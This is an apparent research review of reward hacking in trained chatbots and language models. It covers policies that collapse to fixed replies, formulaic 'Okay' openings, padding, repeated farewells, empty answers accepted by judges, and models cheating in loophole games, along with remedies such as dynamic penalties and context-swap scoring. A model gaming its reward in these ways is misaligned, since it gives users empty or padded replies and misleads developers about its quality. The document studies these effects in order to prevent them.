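An empty answer's advantage is about 2.5 if it is the only answer accepted, but about 0.54 if five correct answers are accepted alongside it. Early in training, an accepted empty answer was worth about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the gap.

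To allow for the competition, Lyu and colleagues also calculated the average advantage of each kind of answer, counting rejections as well as acceptances. If a is its acceptance rate and q is the share of the policy's answers that the judge accepts, this is

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

When multiplied by propensity, it separated the exploited answers from the others slightly better than exposure did. The product is also close to the gradient derived above, with V(c) replaced by an average over all contexts. For the acknowledgement with a propensity of 3 per cent and an acceptance rate of 70 per cent, the product is as follows.

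| Share of the policy's replies that the rater accepts | Average advantage of the acknowledgement | Advantage × propensity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1.25 | 0.038 |
| 62 per cent | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| 70 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| 97 per cent | −1.58 | −0.047 |

The acknowledgement receives 5.4 rewards a step in every row. In the first row, it would probably spread fast. For one of the winning answers in the two-kind runs, the same formula gives about 0.02, roughly half as much. DialoGPT's score falls in the second row, where the push is positive but small, and people's score falls in the last.

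Other work links difficulty to empty or dishonest solutions. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played games with deliberate loopholes, and most cheated more as the games got harder. In the programming experiments by Deng and colleagues, putting the easy problems first made the loophole take over sooner than many other orders did. They suggest this happens because the hard problems pile up late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the loophole. In conversation, the hard prompts would be those where the policy's own attempts usually fail, such as a message full of references it can't follow.

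### How far this carries over to conversation

The judges in the exposure experiments were wrong to accept an empty answer, since they had the reference answer to compare it with, but a rater who accepts "okay" after a statement is usually right. Exposure is calculated the same way in both cases, though acceptance rates may be higher and steadier for acknowledgements than for stray symbols.

The planting is a bigger limitation, because no empty answer took hold in the three control runs without it. The original model's exposure was about 70 times too low for any to do so. An older chatbot that often said "I don't know" would have needed no planting, but a recent assistant that seldom gives a bare "okay" may be more like the controls. Lyu and colleagues also tested only one small policy, for 300 steps, with kinds of answer they already knew about, and a larger model might find others.

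Training reliably reaches an acknowledgement only under certain conditions. The initial policy must produce it often enough, it must score above the policy's average in the contexts where it appears, and any penalty for drifting from the initial policy must be weak enough to let it spread.

Even a high starting rate doesn't determine how soon this would happen. Across 325 training runs, Deng and colleagues found that a policy that used the loophole more at the start could take longer to adopt it fully, and that repeating a run with a different random seed changed the timing. Sampling more solutions to each problem tended to make the policy adopt the loophole sooner, probably because a rare behaviour then had more chances to appear and earn a reward. Whether a policy that says "okay" once in a thousand replies ever learns to depend on it could likewise depend on how many replies are sampled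 for each prompt.

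## What trained dialogue systems converge on

Chatbots trained on a rater's scores often end up repeating themselves, though seldom with a bare "okay". Some now give everyone the same complete reply. Others write a different reply each time but begin or end it the same way.

### One reply for every conversation

Deriu and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2022, when they used automatic metrics as rewards to expose the metrics' weaknesses. They trained Blenderbot, a neural chatbot built at Facebook, against each of six metrics on each of three conversation datasets, PersonaChat, DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues (conversations about emotional experiences). Three of the metrics came from USR. One checks whether a reply belongs to its context, one measures how predictable its words are, and the third is USR's combined score. The others were MAUDE, ATT (an automated Turing test), and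 the likelihood that Blenderbot's own language model gives to a reply.

Each run lasted 15 epochs of 500 updates. Deriu and colleagues repeated every run ten times and kept the one with the highest reward. By their count, the policy settled on a single fixed reply in 13 of the 18 combinations. It copied the context in three others, sometimes with small changes such as "I" for "you", and filled in a template with words from the context in the remaining two.

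The fixed reply beat the human average in 12 of the 13 combinations. The table shows seven of them. On DailyDialog, for example, MAUDE scores averaged 0.898 for human replies and 0.664 for the original Blenderbot's replies, while the fixed reply scored 0.985.

| Metric and collection | The policy's most common reply | Share of outputs | Score | Human replies' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE, DailyDialog | "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" | 99% | 0.985 | 0.898 |
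| MAUDE, Empathetic Dialogues | A wish to be a child again | 96% | 0.976 | 0.942 |
| MAUDE, PersonaChat | Two questions, about work and free time | 70% | 0.933 | 0.951 |
| USR word predictability, PersonaChat | A stay-at-home mother wondering what to do with her life | 94% | 0.852 | 0.267 |
| USR fit to context, PersonaChat | A declaration of love for music and a question about it | 80% | 0.977 | 0.927 |
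| Blenderbot likelihood, Empathetic Dialogues | "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" | 47% | 0.333 | 0.264 |
| ATT, PersonaChat | Exclamation marks, asterisks and swear words | 14% | 0.813 | 0.002 |

The apology followed by a question is close to what we would expect from the argument, since it would be a plausible reply to most bad news. It also fits the dataset used for training. With the same likelihood reward on PersonaChat, where strangers get to know each other, the most common reply instead begins with a remark that something sounds like a lot of fun.

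But these replies come from the weakest cases. Deriu and colleagues used an automatic rule that counted a reply as fixed if it made up about 70 per cent of the outputs or more, and only eight of the 13 combinations met it. They classified the other five, including all three likelihood combinations, by hand. In those five, the most common reply made up between 1 and 55 per cent of outputs. When likelihood was the reward, the policy seems to have settled on a family of similar replies, such as a stock reaction followed by a question about hobbies or work.

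None of the replies in the eight clear cases is a bare acknowledgement. Six are mainly statements about the speaker's own life or feelings, which would be out of place in most conversations. Another, about a car, is also out of place. In that DailyDialog conversation, someone asks a Mr Zhang whether his superior has given an answer yet, and he says they had a meeting about it yesterday. The policy replied with a hope that it would work out and a question about what kind of car he had got, and MAUDE scored this reply 0.99.

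Such a reply cannot have scored highly because it fits almost every context. MAUDE and USR's test of fit are both trained contrastively, with one random reply for each true one, so no fixed reply should average above 0.5. Scores of 0.98 are therefore errors, probably on sentences unlike those in the training data. The result supports the argument's fourth premise better than its first, because training found a constant reply that the rater scored highly, but that reply did not have to be widely acceptable or, under ATT, even a sentence.

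Deriu and colleagues also checked how well each metric agreed with people. USR's test of fit did well, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.61, but training on it still led to copying on two datasets and a fixed reply on the third. The check used replies from people and ordinary chatbots, which presumably included nothing like those that training later produced.

The experiment kept only the best of ten runs, so its results show what training can reach but not what it usually reaches. No people rated the fixed replies, so their acceptance rate among human raters is unknown.

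In one run that Deriu and colleagues also plotted, the most common reply rose from almost none of the outputs to 94 per cent, while the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92. The reply's share dropped temporarily partway through, which they took as a sign that the policy was exploring new strategies. A policy can evidently switch from one constant reply to another that scores better, as happened with the empty answers in mathematics.

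### Emptier replies, and a reward that barely trained

Some policies have collapsed further. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that collapsed into short openings with no content when trained against a language-model judge. In spoken conversation, a policy can say nothing at all. In a side experiment for *SteerDuplex*, Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues (2026) trained a speech model that listens and talks at the same time on one kind of reward at a time, then sampled 96 outputs from each version. The model gave 25 empty outputs when rewarded only for responding promptly, 47 when rewarded only for the text, and 41 with each of two audio rewards. Combining the rewards reduced the number to four.

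One reward gave the model credit for stopping when the user interrupted, so a model that had never started talking could also earn it. Tyagi and colleagues fixed this by giving credit only if the model had been speaking before the interruption.

A plausibility reward can also teach the policy very little. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained language models to simulate computer environments, such as by predicting what a terminal will print after a command. In one version, a judge decided whether the prediction could plausibly have come from a real environment. Training barely converged, mainly because the judge rejected too many good predictions. When a prediction was nearly identical to the real output, the judge had no sound basis for deciding which looked more real, so its verdict was mostly noise. Such noise raises the probability of a good prediction about as often as it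 lowers it.

Simulating a terminal is a poor test of the argument about conversation because a terminal has no equivalent of "okay". The correct output of a command to list files is that list. The result does show that a plausibility-based rater has to be reasonably consistent before it can push a policy towards any kind of reply, including a bland one.

The team had more success when it combined automatic correctness checks with a judge that scored five qualities separately. The policy then learned to add self-praise, such as saying that the operation had completed successfully and every field was correct. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Only part of the output was formulaic, because the rest still had to match the environment.

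### Replies that begin with "Okay"

The clearest case of a spreading acknowledgement comes from a counselling chatbot. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward came from a model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. At each of the 200 training steps, the chatbot wrote 16 replies to each of 32 conversations.

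When the policy was tested at intervals on 1,000 other conversations, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. MindEval provided a measure of quality separate from the reward. In this benchmark, the chatbot talks to simulated patients and a language model rates the conversations from 1 to 6. The MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, while the reward kept rising. Ratings of the same conversations by two other judge models showed the same decline.

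Scores for natural, unformulaic language fell the most, from 3.29 at the peak to an average of 2.52 late in training. Clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. The chatbot had mainly become repetitive, and the "Okay" was only part of the repetition. By the end, more than 90 per cent of its replies had at least one of 20 bad habits that the researchers later identified, and the average reply had more than four.

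Most of these habits make a reply longer. They include spending three or more sentences restating what the patient just said, asking several questions at once, explaining the science behind a simple exercise, and offering a menu of options. In one printed example, a patient is asked whether they managed to pause when they felt irritated, and answers that the irritation "kinda took over". The reply opens with "Okay", recaps the patient's week, suggests three things to try, and asks which would be workable.

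The replies that begin with "Okay" are not context-independent, because the words that follow depend heavily on what the patient has said. Also, a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences isn't a plausibility-based rater, and it would probably have given a bare "Okay" a low score. The experiment shows that most replies can come to open with an acknowledgement even when an acknowledgement alone isn't enough for a good score.

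The same thing happened in a second task, where Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write short stories using a reward model fitted to readers' preferences. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and the benchmark score had fallen from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100. "Galactic" is not a safe choice, since it fits far fewer stories than "okay" fits conversations. The common factor in the two tasks was therefore that the reward had come to favour a pattern, whether or not the pattern was bland.

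### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues developed Dynalize, a method to stop these habits as they appear. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their reward scores. It looks for flaws common in the replies that score above average for their conversation, since training already discourages the others. When it finds a flaw in replies to at least two conversations, it writes a short description, which joins the list of active penalties if no current penalty covers the same flaw. Each round adds at most one penalty. A smaller language model then checks every new reply against the whole list.

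The reward for reply y in context c becomes

R(c, y) − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that y triggers).

A penalty is removed from the list once sampled replies no longer trigger it. The reward model still supplies the main score, and the penalties change with the policy's habits.

At first, "Okay" spread as an opening just as fast with this method as without it. At step 47, a penalty for conversational filler was added to the list, with "Okay, so" among its examples, and this reduced the opening's share. With the penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80, above the best score from training on the reward model alone. The reward model's score was slightly lower with the penalties, averaging 0.92 over the later checkpoints compared with 1.00 without them.

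The penalised policy still acknowledges the patient in all four of the replies the paper prints. They open with "That sounds lovely", "That makes a lot of sense", "Got it" and a remark that the counsellor is glad the patient has prayer to turn to, and each then asks about something the patient said. Four samples can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that the penalties stopped one phrase from dominating and reduced padding without removing ordinary acknowledgements. That may be the right outcome, because human counsellors acknowledge people too.

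This evidence is limited because the counselling data and the reward model are private, and the comparison uses one run with the penalties and one without. The method can also detect habits only after they have appeared.

### More context and a retrained reward model

"Okay" may have spread because the reward model scored one reply at a time. The earlier replies in the training conversations came from other counsellors, not from the policy. A reward model that received the policy's own previous turns might give repeated replies lower scores.

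Baldo and colleagues tested this by letting the policy talk to a simulated patient for up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the reward was the average of those scores. The MindEval score still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. With Dynalize running, the list of penalties again included stacked questions and menus of options. It also gained new entries, such as opening with formulaic thanks for the patient's honesty and closing by routinely asking whether there was anything else to discuss.

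A reward model with access to the earlier turns can penalise repetition, but it won't necessarily do so. This one learned from psychologists' choices between possible next replies. Those examples probably included few conversations in which the counsellor had already begun three replies the same way, so the model had little chance to learn that this was a fault.

The researchers also tried correcting the reward model. They built about 15,000 new training pairs from replies written during the earlier run. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered none of the penalties and scored highly under the old reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test data was almost unchanged, at 78.6 per cent compared with 78.5 per cent before.

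A policy trained on the new reward model also improved and then declined, and most of the habits it developed were new. Two of them were closer to context-independent replies than anything the old reward model had encouraged. One was ending a conversation with a word or two, such as "Night." or "Talk soon." The other was a generic sign-off with almost no content. The padded reply was the worse one in most of the new pairs, so the retrained reward model may have learned to overvalue brevity. The researchers don't report how common the short replies became.

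Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, offer a general explanation of why such repairs disappoint. Features that a reward model wrongly favours tend to be correlated, so removing one can lead the policy to exploit another. When they trained a small Llama model with a length penalty, its responses became shorter, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy.

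Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses cannot show whether a bias has gone or moved. The difference appears only in what a policy does after training on the corrected reward. That fits the counselling results, where the two reward models looked almost identical on test data but encouraged different habits. However, Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, and several rounds might work better.

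### Why a preference for length changes what is repeated

When a rater favours longer replies, "okay" is a poor complete reply but can still be a good opening. Suppose a reward model gives 0.01 for each word up to 80, and a bonus of 0.1 for beginning with an acknowledgement. "Okay" alone scores 0.11. A 60-word reply about the patient's week scores 0.60, or 0.71 if "okay" is added at the start.

The middle of a reply usually varies with the context because it has to deal with the subject, while openings and closings vary little. If the same opening earns a small bonus in most conversations, the argument about context-independent replies applies to the opening.

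An opening can also spread without earning any bonus. Writing the reply as words w₁ to wₙ, its log-probability is a sum:

log π(y | c) = log π(w₁ | c) + log π(w₂ | c, w₁) + … + log π(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Each update applies a single score to the whole reply, so the first word is weighted by the same score as every other word. If replies that begin with "Okay" tend to continue with a long summary, and the reward model scores long summaries highly, "Okay" becomes more common along with them. The counselling results could reflect this effect or a reward for the word itself. Scoring the same replies with and without "Okay" would show how much of the reward came from the word.

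Padding is a familiar effect of this kind of training. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that models trained on such rewards pad their text with repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next in DailyDialog conversations. A judge with access to the true reply scored each prediction on its similarity in meaning and on whether it contained all the information in that reply. This judge is quite different from a plausibility-based rater, because it would score a bare "okay" poorly whenever the person had said something of substance.

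The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the policy got worse at the task. The average log-probability it gave the true human replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, or to −10.2 for a version that wrote out its reasoning first. Two people compared the models' replies with the real ones without knowing which were which. They preferred the original model's reply 36.5 per cent of the time, never preferred one from a judge-trained model, and preferred the reply of a model trained to imitate the human replies 47 per cent of the time.

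The judge-trained replies had become very long, with repeated affirmations, needless questions and details restated from the conversation. Some listed several possible replies in brackets. These habits make sense as a way to reduce risk under this judge, because leaving out information lowers the score, while including unnecessary information may barely affect it. A policy that can't predict what the person will say therefore benefits from covering many possibilities. Saying more is the cautious choice under a rater that checks for completeness and tolerates padding, whereas saying less is safer under one that checks only for coherence.

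Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and tried a reward based on length, but other tricks replaced them. The tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use for training. A better rater might therefore have prevented some of the damage.

### A chatbot that kept saying goodbye

Repeated closings have also appeared in a chatbot in public use, and a preference for length did not cause them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant partly on a model that predicted whether a user would react to a message with a heart. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, and tried each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

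The version that gave most weight to hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the baseline. It also began to overuse farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent in the baseline to 2.0 per cent with a small weight on hearts and 2.8 per cent with a larger one. Average length changed by only 2 per cent. The training data probably caused the increase in farewells, because users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The reward model had learned to associate farewells with hearts, and the policy started ending conversations that weren't over. Both versions also produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

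The farewell rate was only 2.8 per cent, and the rewards for helpfulness and safety probably helped to limit it. But Han and colleagues found some conversations in which the most heavily trained version said goodbye at every turn. This was most common when the user's message was unclear or contained no definite request. In one conversation, the user typed gibberish several times and then "ok", and the chatbot wished them well and said "Bye!" each time. Messages like these contain almost nothing specific to respond to, so few replies would fit them better than a stock one.

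## What changes when the rater also checks for information

If acknowledgements do well because the rater never checks whether a reply is informative, adding that check should remove their advantage. Researchers have tried this with human raters, trained metrics and hand-written rewards. The advantage mostly shrinks as expected, but some of the new checks also accept replies that are just as uninformative.

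### A second question for human raters

Adiwardana and colleagues averaged the percentages of sensible and specific replies and called the result the sensibleness and specificity average. GenericBot scored 70 per cent for sensibleness and 0 for specificity, so its average is 35 per cent. DialoGPT ranks higher, with an average of 51 per cent.

The threshold for attempting a specific reply falls too. Suppose a reply earns half a point for making sense and half a point for being specific. A generic reply that makes sense 70 per cent of the time now averages 0.35. A specific reply still scores 1 if it makes sense and 0 if it doesn't, so it has the higher expected score when its probability of making sense, p, is above 0.35 instead of 0.70. By the earlier estimate, at least half of DialoGPT's specific attempts made sense, so DialoGPT should have copied GenericBot under the old scoring but not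 under the new one.

More generally, if specificity has weight w and raters accept the generic reply in a fraction a of contexts, the threshold is (1 − w)a.

| Weight on specificity | Generic reply passes 70% of the time | Passes 90% of the time | Always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3/4 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Under a pure plausibility rater, a specific reply could at best tie with "okay". As the last column shows, it needs to fit only half the time when the rater weights plausibility and information equally. But the threshold stays above zero, so "okay" is still the better choice in a context where the policy's specific replies would almost never fit.

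Workers agreed less about specificity than about sensibleness. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Noisy labels restore part of the generic reply's advantage. If workers got the specificity label wrong for one sensible reply in five, the generic reply would average 0.42 and a fitting specific reply 0.90, which would raise the threshold from 0.35 to about 0.47. However, none of GenericBot's replies counted as specific, so workers seem to have little trouble recognizing the most obvious stock phrases.

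Adiwardana and colleagues used the average to compare chatbots, not to train one. Their result shows that checking for information changes which kind of reply has the higher expected score, but not that training would lead a policy to prefer that kind of reply.

### Penalising replies that are likely everywhere

In 2015, Li and colleagues proposed a remedy for networks trained by imitation. Instead of the most probable reply, the system picks the one with the highest value of

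log p(y | c) − λ log p(y),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The second term is the reply's probability regardless of context, so a reply that is likely everywhere loses the most. With ρ again standing for p(y | c) / p(y), the same quantity is

log ρ + (1 − λ) log p(y).

At λ = 0, the score is ordinary likelihood. At λ = 1, it measures only how strongly a reply is tied to the context, and it ranks replies as an ideal contrastive rater would. With the probabilities from the earlier example, the remark about evening calls ranks above "okay" once λ exceeds about 0.59.

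Li and colleagues kept the same network and added a penalty only to how it chose its replies. Before the change, four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32 per cent of its output on film dialogue. With the penalty, the number of different words as a share of all words more than tripled. The system's reply to "How much time do you have here?" changed from "I don't know." to "Not long enough. Sorry, sir."

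Not every change was an improvement. The new reply to "I'm losing my grip" was "I'm the only one in the world." A sentence can have a low p(y) because it is informative or because nobody would say it, and Li and colleagues found that the penalty allowed ungrammatical replies. They fixed this by penalising only the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence.

They also tried a second version. By Bayes' theorem, the objective above ranks replies in the same order as

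(1 − λ) log p(y | c) + λ log p(c | y).

The last term measures how easily someone could guess the context from the reply. Nobody could guess Lisbon from "That makes sense", while the remark about evening calls at least suggests that someone is moving abroad. The system couldn't compute this term until a reply was complete, so it listed candidates by ordinary likelihood and then reordered them. On film dialogue, this version increased the variety of words much less than the first did. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fact that nearly all the candidates were already dull.

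For Twitter conversations, judges preferred the reordered replies to the original network's. But Li and colleagues had instructed them to prefer specific replies, so the comparison is weak evidence of what people would choose unprompted. In a separate test without that instruction, the reordered replies averaged 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality, but that test did not include the original network's replies.

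Recent reward models may lean the opposite way. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token response to a set of questions about values. The models overvalued common tokens, as if λ were negative. A token is a word or part of one, so the study tested responses similar to "okay", but its questions were not casual conversation.

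### Scoring the same reply in other contexts

A developer can apply the same idea to any rater, including one that doesn't work with probabilities. Score the reply in its own context, score it again in contexts drawn at random, and subtract:

D(c, y) = R(c, y) − average of R(c′, y) over random contexts c′.

With the graded scores from the earlier example, the two replies to the woman whose sister is moving come out as follows.

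| Reply | Own context | Average in the other two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That makes sense." | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| "She'll be on the same clock as you, so evening calls will still work." | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The remark's lead grows from 0.30 to 0.65. A policy that gives everyone the same reply does even worse. Its average score before the subtraction is the average of R(c, y) over all contexts, and the test subtracts that same average, leaving exactly zero.

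This holds even when the rater is wrong. The fixed reply about a car, which averaged 0.985 under the metric MAUDE, would drop to about zero because the error is the same in every context. True human replies would keep 0.29 on average, based on the scores Sinha and colleagues found for true and random replies.

Subtracting the full average goes too far, however, because gibberish that scores 0 everywhere also has a difference of zero, so it ties with an acknowledgement that everyone accepts. Subtracting only a fraction μ of the average avoids this tie. With yes-or-no labels, a generic reply that passes 70 per cent of the time then averages (1 − μ) × 0.70, which is 0.35 at μ = 1/2. That score and the threshold for a specific reply that fits almost nowhere else are both the same as under the specificity average.

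Stock replies matched to the type of turn also keep part of their advantage. Suppose raters accept "okay" after 90 per cent of statements and 10 per cent of questions, and the two are equally common. The average acceptance rate for "okay" is then 0.50, so a policy that says it only after statements scores 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. If the developer swaps statements only for other statements, the average becomes 0.90 and the score falls to zero.

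It also matters which average one subtracts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, rescored responses under wrong prompts and a generic one as a diagnostic, but their main experiment subtracted the average score of other responses to the same prompt. That leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged, so "okay" would keep its rank. It can also lead developers to choose worse training data when they use the scores to select from many prompts. On one collection, it lowered the average helpfulness of the chosen responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale for all six of the main reward models tested.

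Scoring each response under both its own prompt and the other prompt in a pair separates a general preference for one prompt from a preference for responses that match their prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) did this with pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. Responses written for the version with a white person scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the one with a black person. Responses written for the version with a black person also scored higher under the white version, but by only 0.153. Half the difference between these two gaps, about 0.09, is the bonus a response gets for being scored under its own prompt. The bonus for gender was about 0.15. The reward model was evidently sensitive to a single changed detail, but its scores have no natural scale for judging how large the effect is.

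### Reward models that take more account of the prompt

Other evidence suggests that reward models often depend too little on the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took response pairs from a reward model's training data and replaced each prompt with others from the same collection. The reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses stayed centred on its original value. They attribute this to training in which each pair usually appears with only one prompt, so the model can learn to widen the gap from the responses alone.

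A reward model like that is close to the worst case for the argument, since one response could win under every prompt. That response needs only the features that the reward model scores highly regardless of the question, so it doesn't have to be an acknowledgement.

Mao and colleagues split the gap between two responses into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. The prompt-free part is the number d for which

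average over prompts of σ(gap − d) = 1/2,

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Once d is removed, neither response is favoured until the prompt is known. Suppose the remark about evening calls beats "That makes sense" by 3 after the news about Lisbon and loses by 2 in each of the other two conversations. With the three weighted equally, d is about −0.95, a general preference for the acknowledgement. The plain average would be −0.33, because the one large win pulls it up. Mao and colleagues likewise warn that a plain average doesn't properly capture what the reward model thinks of a response alone. Their own version gives more weight to prompts that are likely to produce the two responses.

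They then trained reward models first on pairs with a small prompt-free part and later on the rest. These models did better than strong baselines on standard tests, which suggests that the neglect of prompts comes partly from how developers order the data.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) returned to guessing the context from the reply in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, and used the size of its error when training the reward model. Responses from which the decoder can recover the prompt end up with higher rewards, and a reply like "That makes sense" contains almost no information about the prompt.

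To test the result, they lengthened good responses in two ways, keeping one version on topic and letting the other drift slightly. An ordinary reward model preferred the on-topic version 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while the new model preferred it 64.2 per cent of the time. The new model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of agreement with people's choices, rose from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent. The decoder alone couldn't tell responses that people preferred from ones they rejected, so it measures little besides relevance and is useful only as an addition to a reward model.

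*RMGAP* (2026) builds a similar test. Given several responses, a language model writes a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response is the only sensible one. A reward model that ignored prompts would rank any two responses the same way under both of their prompts, so it would be right for one prompt and wrong for the other, scoring exactly 50 per cent.

### Harder negatives

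The obvious way to add this check to a contrastive metric is to change its negative examples. Lan and colleagues replaced purely random negatives with ones that resemble the true reply, drawing a batch of candidates and favouring the most similar. They also added positive examples written by a chatbot and filtered out those that looked wrong.

One of their examples is close to a context-independent reply. A chatbot asked to say a little about itself answered "Ok, thank you very much". This reply scored 0.99 on an older metric trained on random negatives and 0.29 on PONE. People's ratings, on the same scale, averaged 0.20.

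It isn't clear that the harder negatives caused the improvement. On replies from one chatbot, the correlation with human scores was 0.40 for the older metric, 0.42 with only the harder negatives, 0.50 with only the extra positive examples, and 0.51 with everything together.

In theory, harder negatives could even raise the score of an acknowledgement. Suppose people say "okay" after 2 per cent of turns. With random negatives, it gets the usual neutral score of 0.5. If the negatives must resemble the true reply, "okay" will rarely be among them when the true reply is about Lisbon. If it makes up only 0.5 per cent of the negatives there, its ideal score rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005), or 0.8. Negatives that are close in topic train a metric to tell one remark about Lisbon from another. A developer who wanted the metric to learn that "okay" is a poor reply would have to include it among the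 negatives on purpose.

### Rewards that look at later turns

The three-part reward that Li and colleagues designed in 2016 was an early attempt to train a chatbot to be informative. Its largest part, coherence, combines the probability of the reply given the conversation with the probability of the preceding turn given the reply, each adjusted for length. The information-flow part is

−log cos(h₁, h₂),

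where h₁ and h₂ are vectors that represent two successive turns by the same speaker. If the speaker says "okay" twice, the cosine is 1 and the reward is 0, the lowest possible.

The remaining part penalises the chatbot for a turn that makes the other speaker likely to reply with one of eight dull phrases, such as "I have no idea", on the theory that a good turn is easy to answer. It doesn't penalise the chatbot for saying those phrases itself.

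Li and colleagues had two copies of the chatbot talk to each other for up to five turns, and credited each turn with the rewards that followed it. They started from a network already trained to maximize mutual information, because an ordinary network's replies would have varied too little for the reward to improve them.

The new policy's simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average before becoming dull or repetitive, compared with 3.40 for the starting network and 2.68 for ordinary imitation. This measure also relied on a list of eight dull phrases, so it somewhat favoured a policy trained to avoid provoking them. Better evidence comes from human judges, who preferred the new policy to the starting network by 40 per cent to 36 when comparing single replies and by 72 per cent to 12 when comparing whole conversations. A rater who scored one reply at a time would have missed nearly all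 of the improvement.

The reward still missed some repetition. In one conversation, the two copies asked each other's name and age, answered "Daniel" and "Twelve", and repeated the exchange indefinitely. Neither speaker's turn resembled their previous one, so the information-flow reward did not penalize the loop, and the policy had access to only the last two turns. Each answer was a proper reply to the question before it, but after the first round none added new information.

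CollabLLM, a 2025 method for training large language models, rewards a candidate reply based on how the conversation goes afterward, with a second model playing the user. In principle, such a reward can detect when an empty reply makes the other person's next message worse.

Niu and Bansal (2020), in *AVGOUT*, point out another weakness of a fixed list of dull phrases. Once training removes those phrases, others tend to take their place, much as new habits replaced penalised ones in the counselling chatbot. Their alternative keeps a running average of the probability the model gives each word, and treats a word as dull if the model currently overuses it. They used this average in several ways, including to reward replies made of rarer words.

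People rated replies in technical-support conversations for plausibility and richness of content. The diversity reward raised richness from 2.62 to 2.88 and plausibility from 3.46 to 3.61. Scores were higher, at 3.47 for richness and 3.83 for plausibility, when Niu and Bansal instead labelled each training reply with its diversity and asked the trained model for a fairly diverse reply. Both methods added content without making the replies less plausible. But the models sometimes produced misspelled words, which count as rare, and in one printed example the policy trained on the reward replied "thanks for the tip".

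### The costs of rewarding specificity

Copying the context defeats many of these checks. A copy scores well in its own context and badly in others, so it does almost as well as possible on the swap test. It also makes the context very easy to guess, which is what the second mutual-information objective and Lu's decoder reward. Some of the policies that Deriu and colleagues trained had already learned to copy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats overlap as a bias to correct, and measures it as the share of words in a reply that also appear in the query. An exact copy has an overlap of 100 per cent, and the remark about evening calls has very little. A paraphrase would also score low on this measure, even though it adds no information.

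Invented detail is harder to catch. Suppose a policy answers the woman whose sister is moving with an unsupported claim that the cheapest flights to Lisbon leave on Tuesdays. Even a rater told to reject factual errors may not know when flights are cheapest. If raters catch a share d of such inventions and mark them as not making sense, inventing scores 1 − d on average. When raters check only for sense, inventing beats a stock reply like GenericBot's if they catch fewer than 30 per cent of the false details. Under the specificity average, that threshold rises to 65 per cent.

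Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reward responses that are on topic but false. It can also undervalue refusals, which may look off-topic beside a harmful answer that does what the user asked. For the smaller of their two reward models, accuracy on safety questions fell from 83.2 to 79.1 per cent, even though they switched the new term off in extreme cases. Any penalty for replies that are likely in every context can also undervalue a truthful "I don't know".

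An acknowledgement is sometimes the best reply. If someone writes "I'll ring you back in ten minutes", "Okay" is all they need. Yet "Okay" can score at most 0.5 on the specificity average, while a needless remark about what to discuss on the phone can score 1. People scored 86 per cent on this average in free conversation. A chatbot that made sense only 90 per cent of the time, but was specific whenever it did, would score 90 per cent, even though it would talk nonsense about three times as often as people do. A developer could avoid this by asking about specificity only when the turn calls for it, or by including prompts in the reward model's training data for which "Okay" is the preferred reply.
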